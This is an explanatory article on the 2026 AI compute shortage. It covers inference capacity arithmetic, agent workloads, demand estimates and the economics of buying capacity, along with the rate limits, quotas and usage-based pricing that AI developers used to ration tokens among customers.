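# Compute rationing between AI developers and their customers, and its effects on safety work

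## What does it mean for an AI company to run out of computing capacity?

Companies that sell access to AI models run them on a limited stock of specialised chips. In 2026 their customers wanted more output than the chips could produce. Developers capped how much each customer could use, cloud companies chose whom to serve first, and even Google rented chips from another company to cover the gap. Rationing means dividing scarce capacity by limits, queues or priority instead of raising the price until demand fits supply. It matters for AI safety because much of the work that finds or prevents harm depends on the same models, and so needs the same chips.

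A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in chunks called tokens, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies also measure and bill use in tokens. A developer first trains a model, which can take tens of thousands of processors running for weeks or months, and then runs it to answer requests, which is called inference. Most of this work happens on GPUs, chips sold mainly by Nvidia and rented by the GPU-hour. People use the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets customers send requests from their own software and pay by use.

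A developer's inference capacity is the number of tokens per second that its chips can produce for a given model and request length. The developer runs out when it can't meet customers' demand at a speed they will tolerate. Capacity changes with the length of requests, so a company can run short with the same chips and the same customers if those customers start sending longer requests.

A developer can run out of capacity for customers while some of its chips are in use for training and experiments. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim cited reports that research and development took roughly 60 percent of total compute, and said companies constantly trade this off against serving users. Customer shortages therefore result partly from how the developer divides its chips between these uses.

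### From chip factory to customer

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent them out. Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing capacity and sell tokens. Their customers include individuals with subscriptions and companies whose products send requests to the models all day.

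These roles overlap, and Google has most of them. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that its cloud business rents out both its own chips and Nvidia's, and that the APIs for its Gemini models processed about 22 billion tokens per minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. He added that Google remained "supply constrained". According to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*, Google also agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, the rocket company that also runs the Grok chatbot, as "bridge capacity" for Gemini's business customers.

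Google can keep a chip for its own products and research (first-party use), rent it to a cloud customer, or use it to serve Gemini to someone who pays by the token, but a chip committed to one of these uses is unavailable for the others.

### How a model answers a request

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the two stages of inference, prefill and decode. In prefill, the AI model processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one, called keys and values, in a "KV cache". In decode, it writes the output one token at a time. Each new token draws on the whole cache and adds its own entry, so the chips don't have to process the earlier text again.

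The prefill stage does a lot of arithmetic on data that the chips load once, so arithmetic speed limits it. The decode stage does little arithmetic per token, but at every step the chips have to read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the KV cache from memory, so memory speed limits it.

Reading the weights takes the same time whether one person or five hundred people are waiting for their next token. Providers therefore group many users' requests into a batch, and one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. In an example from Lockwood's *Continuous batching*, a fourth request arrives after step 3 and has to wait until a fixed batch finishes at step 6, although the GPU has room for it. Continuous batching instead fills each place in the batch as soon as it becomes free. Modular, a company that makes serving software, points out that a new request with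 a very long input can then delay the next token for everyone already in the batch. The usual remedy is to split the processing of that input, called prefill, into chunks and fit them in between the other requests' tokens.

### One rack, worked through

Epoch AI's example is one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, called GB200s, serving Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, slightly more than the average request in one large set of usage data.

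At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 GB. The rack's memory can deliver 576 TB per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 ms and 1,000 output tokens take about 868 ms, however many users share the passes. Reading each user's KV cache adds roughly 0.5 ms over the whole answer, and prefill adds one more pass through the weights, so moving the data for a batch of *B* users takes 869 + 0.5*B* ms. The arithmetic takes about 1 ms per user for the input and 0.5 ms for the output, or 1.5*B* ms for the batch.

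Chips can calculate while their memory is moving data, so the rack can work on one batch's prefill during another batch's decode. The time per batch is then whichever total is larger:

$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{ms}$$

Throughput is 1,000*B* output tokens divided by *t*. Putting a few batch sizes into the formula gives:

| Users in the batch | Time per batch | Rack's output, tokens per second | Each user's speed, tokens per second |
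|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 380 |
| 3,480 | 5.22 s | 667,000 | 190 |

Going from one user to 100 multiplies the rack's output by about 95 and slows each user by only 5%. Output keeps rising until about 870 users, when the arithmetic takes as long as the data movement. Beyond that point, adding users doesn't increase the rack's total output, so each new user slows everyone else down. The rack has run out of capacity in the sense that it can still accept more work, but answers take longer and longer.

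All of this is idealised. Epoch AI's fuller version includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead for the large one to check, and it puts the rack at 610,000 or 640,000 tokens per second (the article has both figures). Epoch AI then fitted its model to 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. The best fit had the chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a delay of 5 ms per token on top. That brings the rack down to about 400,000 tokens per second. (A 5 ms delay would also hold a user to roughly 200 tokens per second, so the last column of the table is a guide to the pattern and no more.)

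Even 400,000 may be too high. The test data came from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* (2026) has results for the same type of rack, model family and request length. A chip handles 13,143 tokens per second when each user gets 50 per second, 6,866 when each gets 74, and 1,548 when each gets 99. These counts appear to include input tokens. If they do, only about a ninth of the tokens are output, and a 72-chip rack would produce roughly 105,000 output tokens per second at 50 per user. Epoch AI assumes that users will accept 35 tokens per second, which probably explains some of the gap, but either figure could be off by a factor of a few.

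The SemiAnalysis results show the trade-off between speed and output more clearly than the level of output. Doubling the speed for each user cuts the chip's output by nearly nine tenths. Promising fast answers therefore uses up much of a developer's capacity, and a developer that is short of chips can get more tokens out of them by making everyone wait longer.

### Why long requests and agents use up so much

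In Epoch AI's model, raising the input from 8,000 tokens to 25,000 lowers the turning point from about 870 users to about 130. Each input token has to be compared with the ones before it, so the arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. A pass through the weights still takes the same time, so arithmetic becomes the limit with far fewer users. Across all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, the same increase in input cuts total output to less than a third, and moving from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 cuts it by a factor of 40.

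Agents send many of these longer requests. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each step is a new call to the model, and each call sends the whole history again. The total input therefore grows with the square of the number of calls, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes. If every call added 2,000 tokens to the history, for example, ten calls would send 110,000 tokens in total, and thirty calls would send 930,000.

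Records of real use support this. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each user request led to an average of 8.8 model calls. The median call re-read about 119,000 tokens of history, read 875 new tokens and wrote 214. The totals work out to an average of about 1.4 million tokens read and fewer than 5,000 written per request.

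*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of records, from Microsoft's office software, and directly compares an agent with a chat service. A research agent made 9.4 model calls per user message, compared with 2.5 for the chat service. The agent's median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call.

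These numbers shouldn't be multiplied straight into Epoch AI's formula, which treats each request as a single exchange and counts the work of reading all its input afresh. Providers avoid most of that work by keeping the KV cache from one call to the next. In the developers' sessions, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, and API prices for such tokens are roughly a tenth of the normal rate. But the chips still have to hold the cache and read it for every token they generate. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar share, 94–97%, on three other sets of agent records. It explains that the caches fill the memory, so fewer users fit in a batch and the arithmetic units sit idle. A provider serving agents may well run out of memory before it runs out of arithmetic capacity.

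Arya and colleagues estimated that an unusually heavy research session (the 99th percentile) needs 81.6 GiB of cache, more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The figure is rough because they couldn't disclose the layout of Microsoft's actual models and instead used that of Llama-2-70B, an older public model. On Epoch AI's numbers, Kimi K2.6 stores only about a ninth as much per token as Llama-2-70B. The share of time that caches sit unused doesn't depend on the layout. The model was running for just 5.6% of the time that the sessions' caches would occupy memory. For the rest, the caches would sit unused until a tool finished or a person replied.

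A provider short of memory can discard idle caches to make room, but if the user comes back, the next call has to process the entire history again. That extra computation makes the shortage worse. Zhu and colleagues found that these cache misses, mostly after the user had paused to read and type, caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did. Arya and colleagues replayed the research agent's busiest hour with a tenth of the memory needed to keep everything. Under the common rule of discarding whatever has gone unused longest, 63% of calls had to start over.

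The argument that agents put more load on memory than chat users do applies only per user. Microsoft's chat service had about 349,000 live sessions at once, and together they put a load on memory comparable to that of agents.

### What customers see, and why it lasts

A provider with more requests than it can finish can refuse some, which gives the customer's software an error message, or queue them, which makes answers slow. If the queue grows too long, requests time out, the customers' software sends them again, and the added load can take the whole service down. The provider can also set usage limits beforehand. Scientific American reported that in the spring of 2026 heavy users of Claude complained of hitting five-hour limits within 20 minutes. A software fault can also cause slow answers and outages, so they don't prove a shortage. The time of day is a useful clue, because inference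 peaks while people are awake and training runs around the clock.

For customers who rent machines instead of buying tokens, running out means there are none to rent. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said large blocks of committed capacity at AWS, the company's cloud division, were mostly sold out through 2027, with part of 2028 already allocated. Amazon was holding some capacity back for customers who rent on demand, but users reported trouble getting even ordinary machines that way.

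More money doesn't fix the shortage quickly. Heim attributes it to suppliers that can't grow tenfold or a hundredfold at short notice, as software companies are used to doing. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers still wanted more. But a partly empty chip factory can ruin its owner, so TSMC has reason to doubt its customers' highest forecasts. Memory makers lack factory space, and the few firms that can build such factories are fully booked. Data centres need power, often from gas turbines, and the turbine industry had not grown for a decade. Developers also have reason to be cautious, because they can't predict demand well and must pay for chips they don't use. Renting capacity takes time as well. Google's contract with SpaceX became public in June 2026, and the monthly payments start in October.

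## Why did demand for tokens outrun supply in 2026?

A developer has to order chips well before it knows how many customers the chips will serve. In 2026, token use grew several times faster than the stock of chips, largely because agents took over much of the work. The exact ratio is hard to estimate because nobody measures demand for tokens directly.

### How much the chips could produce

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks like the one in the example above. Another 21,000 racks hold the newer GB300 chip, which calculates 50% faster. Together these chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, supply roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that if all of them served Kimi K2.6, they would produce 20 billion output tokens per second when requests have 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion at 25,000 and 500 million at 128,000.

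These totals could be well off. Real racks may produce as little as a quarter of what Epoch AI assumes. The estimate leaves out all other AI chips, and including them could raise it by up to two and a half times. It also ignores the roughly 60% of developers' computing that goes to research and development, which roughly cancels out the first omission. Installation delays would still lower the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The leading closed models may also be larger than Kimi K2.6, in which case each chip produces fewer tokens. Epoch AI published the May estimate in a series for informal and opinionated pieces, so it's best to treat it as a rough guide.

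Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grows about 3.4 times a year. The world's total arithmetic speed grows at that rate, and it sets the long-run limit because total memory speed grows faster, at 4.1 times a year. Some later figures are lower and others are higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. But Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for agents' requests grew much faster than computing power, which rose 2.6 times. Growth anywhere in this range is well below the tenfold growth that Epoch AI reports for demand.

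### Four ways to guess at demand

Developers know how many tokens they served, which isn't the same as how many their customers wanted. Epoch AI works from four proxies.

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its platforms, and its volume had been growing about tenfold a year. That count very likely includes input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, Google was generating about 130 million output tokens per second. Many of these were in the summaries above search results, which appear whether or not the user asks for one and don't need a trillion-weight model. Those summaries are little evidence of demand for the large models that were in short supply.

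The newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second, also growing about tenfold a year. The estimate counts tokens from small and large models as though they took the same compute to produce. If it includes input, much of that input may have been read from a cache, which takes little compute.

Both counts measure served tokens, which are limited by what providers' chips can produce. If served tokens grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4 times, other changes must explain the difference, such as smaller models, cached input or the use of chips that had been idle. Tenfold therefore probably overstates the growth in demand for any one size of model. During a shortage, however, served tokens also understate demand because they leave out customers whom the provider turned away. Pichai reported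 a quarterly rise in Gemini API traffic equivalent to growth of about 3.6 times a year. That's close to the growth in supply, as one would expect from a company short of chips, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

The other two proxies start from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens per output token and arrives at about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. But the coding agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded read nearly 300 tokens for every one they wrote, and at that ratio the figure drops below 90,000. (The load on the chips wouldn't drop in proportion, because requests with so much history are the hardest to serve.)

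Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about 5 million output tokens at the price of Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million at the price of Kimi K2.6. Apple is a very rich company, though, and these engineers' actual spending could be far below the limit.

Epoch AI estimates worldwide demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. It starts with 30 million software engineers, applies the 47% share of developers who used AI daily in a 2025 survey, and assumes each of those engineers uses AI at Meta's or Apple's level. The low end uses Meta's average, and the high end assumes each engineer spends Apple's full allowance on a cheap model. The estimate excludes everyone who isn't a software engineer. I read the range as what demand could become if today's heaviest users were typical, rather than as a count of demand in May 2026.

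Alderson's *What next for the compute crunch* also cites a cruder measure of demand, from an executive at the code-hosting site GitHub. Over three months, the number of saved changes to code grew at a rate equivalent to about 14-fold a year. Coding agents probably account for most of the increase, but the tokens used per change may range from a few thousand to many millions.

If demand grows 10 times a year and supply 3.4 times, demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year. The time it needs to catch up depends heavily on which of Epoch AI's figures one pairs:

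| Input tokens per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | Catch-up time if demand starts at 200 million | Catch-up time if demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | already 8 times too high |

The estimates make a shortage in 2026 likely only if long requests dominate, which they apparently did by August. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-step agent work had grown rapidly since November 2025 and now made up most inference traffic. The bottom row is still too pessimistic because it ignores caching.

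### Why some developers ran short first

A world total also doesn't show who has the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest could serve Claude customers only if Anthropic rented it first.

Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Revenue had grown about tenfold in 2025, and a company planning for the same rate would have expected it to less than double in a quarter. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, so the added compute came after the rise in demand. According to Alderson, Anthropic staff described the growth as "genuinely hard to forecast".

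Large developers can get more chips by outbidding other users, but they can't do so indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world total.

### What holds up new capacity

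Memory is one bottleneck. AI chips need stacks of fast memory, which compete with ordinary computer memory for factory capacity. Alderson uses the price of ordinary memory as a gauge, and one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson estimates that memory supply caps AI infrastructure at about 15 gigawatts until 2027. That estimate makes sense only as a limit on new capacity, because AI computing already drew tens of gigawatts by July 2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

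Manufacturers then have to join the processors and memory stacks into a single part, a step called packaging. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that bottlenecks in memory and packaging were growing and affecting companies' access to GPUs.

The finished chips need a building and electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Alderson thinks most delayed projects were waiting for power, memory, other hardware or construction workers, though some commentators took the delays as a sign that investors had lost interest. Local opposition may add to the delays. In *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*, Linford (2026) counted nine candidates for governor who wanted to pause new data centres. SemiAnalysis estimated that 70%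 of the US capacity planned for 2028 would be in 13 states, ten of which were electing governors in November 2026.

Money could become a limit as well. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Even with the money, new factories take years to build. Alderson expects large amounts of new chip-making capacity in 2028. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who also saw no relief before 2028.

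### Buying before demand is known

These delays force developers to bet on future demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in Axios' *AI's compute wars* that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, because the bills would bankrupt the company if demand fell short. He has also signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than take that risk.

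In a memo that leaked in April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, argued that Anthropic had bought too little compute. According to Ojha's *The Compute Crunch*, the memo called Anthropic's purchases a "strategic misstep", blamed them for its usage limits and poor reliability, and credited OpenAI's own capacity for its faster service and higher limits. An internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and OpenAI's at 1.9. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument because it was competing for the same customers, but Axios also found that Anthropic's capacity wasn't keeping pace with demand.

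Economists have a standard rule for such bets, named after a newsvendor who must order the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. Let *p* be the revenue from a unit of capacity that customers use, *c* its cost, and *s* what the firm can recover from a unit that they don't, for example by renting it out. Suppose the firm has bought *Q* units and is considering one more. If demand turns out higher than *Q*, the extra unit earns *p* − *c*. Otherwise it loses *c* − *s*. With *F*(*Q*) as the chance that *Q* covers demand, another unit is worth buying as long as

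$$(1-F(Q))(p-c) > F(Q)(c-s)$$

The firm should therefore stop at the point where

$$F(Q) = \frac{p-c}{p-s}$$

In an invented example, demand will be 3 to 10 times today's capacity, with all values equally likely, and *p* = 2*c*. If unused capacity is worthless (*s* = 0), the right side is one half. The firm buys 6.5 times today's capacity and runs short half the time, when it turns away a fifth of demand on average. If it can recover half the cost of unused capacity (*s* = 0.5*c*), the right side is two thirds, and it buys about 7.7 times today's capacity.

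Even a firm that follows the rule perfectly will often run short, so a shortage doesn't prove that a developer bought too little. The resale value is also easy to overestimate. Unused chips are easy to rent out during a shortage, but a developer will have many to spare mainly if demand is lower than expected, when its rivals may also be trying to rent out theirs.

OpenAI in effect argues that a lost sale costs more than *p* − *c*, because the customer may leave for good. If each unit of unmet demand in the example also costs the firm *c* in future business, the best amount to buy, assuming no resale value, rises from 6.5 to about 7.7.

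Amodei's argument is a reason to buy less. The newsvendor rule maximises average profit, but a firm that follows it can go bankrupt when demand is low. In the example, a firm that buys 6.5 and meets demand of only 3 earns 6*c* and owes 6.5*c*. If it can't survive any loss, it can buy at most 6. If it also has to pay for research that costs 2*c*, it can buy at most 4, and it will run short six times out of seven.

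Anthropic's accounts support both arguments, because each extra unit of capacity for customers looks very profitable but the company as a whole has much less room for error. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the company's filing for its stock market listing that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion and that serving customers' tokens cost $2.4 billion. With that ratio of nearly 7 to 1 and no resale value, under the rule, the invented firm would buy about 9 times today's capacity. But Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, which lowers the ratio to about 1.3 to 1.

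Anthropic has since bought computing capacity on a much larger scale. The October filing showed at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, much of which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. Many of its customers, however, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) puts total commitments in the amended November filing at about $895 billion, and reports that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. Anthropic could take more risk by then because it had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), though that was still only about 15% of what it had committed to spend.

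### Do cheaper tokens relieve a shortage or feed it?

Developers can also get more work out of the chips they have. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

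Prices fall fastest for new capabilities, at 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% per quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

A 13-fold fall in cost may not have offset a tenfold rise in demand, because Roodman and Bye measure what customers pay for a fixed result, not the chips needed to produce it. Part of the fall may come from competition cutting sellers' profits, which frees no chips. Much of the rest probably comes from smaller models that can do what only large ones could do before, which helps only if customers switch to them.

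Lower prices also lead people to use more. Suppose a given amount of work needs one-thirteenth as much computing as before. If customers then ask for 4 times as much work, they need less than a third as many chips as before, but if they ask for 40 times as much, they need about three times as many. The second case is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

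Axios sees this happening in AI because total spending keeps rising as computing costs fall. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* also argues that cheaper AI leads to more spending. Rising spending is weak evidence for the paradox, though, because models became much more capable over the same period. Tunguz says inference prices were static before the shortage. If that's right for the leading models, new capabilities drew customers to them, and lower prices had little effect.

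Cheaper tokens probably relieve the shortage for work that an older or smaller model can handle. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to such models while the largest ones go to uses like coding, where customers will pay more. Efficiency gains haven't yet ended the shortage for frontier models, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand for chips as outstripping supply. Switching to a cheaper model also doesn't help evaluators who have to test the newest one.

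## How do AI developers ration tokens among their customers?

A developer that is short of chips has to decide which customers go without. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the code-hosting company GitHub capped subscribers' usage, began charging by the token for work that a flat fee had covered, blocked some outside software, and turned away some new customers. OpenAI also cancelled a product. The companies relaxed several of these limits later in the year.

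### How a rate limit works

Most API rate limits use some version of the token bucket, an algorithm that network engineers devised long before language models existed. The "tokens" in its name are permits to send data, so it's clearer to call them credits. Each customer has a balance of credits, which refills at a steady rate *r* up to a maximum *b*. If the balance covers the cost of a request, the system accepts the request and deducts the cost. Otherwise the customer's software gets an error and has to try again later. After *t* seconds without an accepted request, a balance of *B* becomes

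$$\min(b,\; B + rt)$$

In a hypothetical example, an evaluation team sends requests of 25,000 tokens each, and each token uses one credit from the team's balance. The balance refills at 1,000 credits per second, up to a maximum of 60,000. A provider would probably advertise this as a limit of 60,000 tokens per minute.

| Time of request | Credits before | Result | Credits after |
|---|---|---|---|
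| 0 s | 60,000 | accepted | 35,000 |
| 5 s | 40,000 | accepted | 15,000 |
| 10 s | 20,000 | refused | 20,000 |
| 15 s | 25,000 | accepted | 0 |
| 40 s | 25,000 | accepted | 0 |

After the initial burst, the team can send one request every 25 seconds, so an evaluation of 1,000 runs takes about seven hours, however many computers the team has.

A customer with a full balance can use up to *b* + *rT* credits in the next *T* seconds. In the example, this is 120,000 tokens in one minute, twice the advertised limit. The provider can prevent such bursts by making *b* smaller, but then a request that needs more than *b* credits can never be accepted. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median call re-read about 119,000 tokens of history. A provider that serves agents therefore needs either a large *b* or a limit that doesn't count cached tokens.

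Rate limits also apply to each customer separately. If 1,000 customers may each use 1,000 tokens per second, together they can request a million tokens per second. A provider that expects most of them to be idle at any moment will have too few chips to meet that demand, so its limits won't protect the service when all of them are using it at once.

### Quotas and peak hours

Subscriptions usually come with quotas. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has two, as Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*. One limits short, intense bursts of use over a five-hour window that starts with the user's first message. The other limits sustained heavy use over a week. A quota resets all at once, unlike a token bucket, which refills gradually, and Vonk schedules heavy work for just after the weekly reset.

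In late March 2026 Anthropic tightened its limits during peak hours, weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time, as Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports. Users' five-hour allowances ran down faster during those hours, but Anthropic said it wasn't reducing their total token limits, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn't* (2026). For a while Anthropic also offered double usage outside peak hours. Some heavy users rearranged their workdays around the peak hours and the times their allowances reset, which was inconvenient for them but moved load to hours when Anthropic had spare chips.

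OpenAI also tried to spread the load by changing its cheaper Plus plan to favour many short sessions across the week over single long ones, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

### Charging by the token

Quotas measured in messages work badly for agents because one message can start hours of work. In early April, OpenAI stopped charging businesses by the message for Codex, its coding agent, and began charging by the token. Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits* notes that this could make small tasks cheaper and large ones much more expensive. OpenAI also ended an offer that had doubled Codex limits for months. In March, Windsurf, another coding tool, had combined quotas with metering by replacing its credits with daily and weekly quotas and selling extra use at API prices.

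GitHub made a similar change to Copilot, its coding assistant. It had previously limited how often customers could use certain models by counting "premium requests". GitHub announced that, from June 1, each plan would include a monthly allotment of credits, and every input, output and cached token would use credits at the model's API rate.

Anthropic used metering to deal with OpenClaw, another developer's agent tool that many people ran on their Claude subscriptions. In early April Anthropic blocked this use and directed the users to its API, where they would pay per token. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the number of users affected in the millions. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of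 its own products and API. People could still run OpenClaw on Claude, but running it all day now cost far more than running it for an hour.

### Turning away customers and cancelling products

On April 20 GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to Copilot's Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, though the free plan stayed open. It said the pause would help protect service for existing customers (GitHub, 2026). A pause limits growth in demand without reducing what existing subscribers get, but GitHub also tightened their usage limits the same day and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan. It offered refunds to subscribers who found the new terms unacceptable.

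Developers can save computing capacity by offering their largest models only on more expensive plans, because those models use the most computing per token. Google limited free access to Gemini 3 in November 2025 after a surge in demand. A developer can go further and release a model only to a few chosen organisations. But it may also do that because it fears misuse, so a restricted release alone is weak evidence of a computing shortage.

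OpenAI decided to drop a whole product, its video generator Sora, partly to free computing power for coding and business tools. It announced the decision in spring 2026 and scheduled the app to go offline on April 26 and the API to follow in September. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was shelving projects because it didn't have the resources for them. OpenAI had to make these choices even as traffic on its API rose from 6 billion tokens per minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026.

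### What happens when the limits aren't enough

If, even with these limits, customers request more tokens than the chips can produce, some requests fail. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, 2026. At that rate, it would be down for about 92 hours a year, compared with 53 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud companies typically maintain.

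Service failures are a bad way to ration tokens because nobody chooses who goes without. They can cut off a company whose product depends on the API as easily as someone trying out a chatbot. David Hsu, founder of the software platform Retool, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down. Some developers also suspected Anthropic of quietly making its main model worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026).

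The availability figure is an imperfect measure of the shortage. It includes any outages caused by software faults, and it probably leaves out requests rejected under a rate limit, since providers don't normally count those as downtime.

### Which limits lasted

By December 2026 the emergency measures had mostly gone, while quotas and metering remained.

| Limit | Start | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
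| Claude Code allowance runs down faster at peak hours | Late March 2026 | Removed for Pro and Max plans on May 6 |
| Claude Code five-hour limit | Before 2026 | Doubled on May 6; dropped for verified Ultra accounts on October 30 |
| Claude Code weekly limit | August 2025 | Raised 50% from May 13; since September 14, 25% above the old standard |
| Pause on Copilot sign-ups | April 20 | GitHub began reopening sign-ups on June 17 |
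| Smaller allowance on ChatGPT's $200 plan | Announced September 29 | Cancelled at the end of October |

Anthropic credited the changes of May 6 to new computing capacity, mainly a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs. It also raised API rate limits for its Opus models that day. A week later it began a limited-time increase in Claude Code's weekly limits (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026), which it then kept extending. With the fourth extension, on August 18, the company said it hoped to make the higher limit permanent but that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks.

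Anthropic made half of the increase permanent. This lowered the limit from 150% of its old level to 125%, a 17% cut, as Anthropic acknowledged in an announcement that Reece (2026) quotes and calls "actually bad news". Subscribers still had a higher limit than in April.

The October change helped only the heaviest users. *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers, but left the weekly allowance unchanged. That allowance is ten times the Pro plan's, although the plan used to be called Max 20x (林, *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, 2026). Anthropic verifies accounts automatically from payment records and other history, to prevent fraud and abuse. The $100 Max plan still has both five-hour and weekly limits, and Ultra subscribers have a separate weekly cap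 on Anthropic's Fable model.

OpenAI reversed a planned cut to usage limits under pressure from customers. On September 29, it had emailed some subscribers to the $200 plan to announce a smaller allowance for Codex and for Work, its agent for office tasks. A month later, McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that it was instead doubling limits on its Pro plans and on Business Premium. But subscribers to the $200 plan who already had a higher allowance only kept it, and the cheaper Plus plan got no increase, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT额度官宣翻倍，但免费重置可能要没了* (2026).

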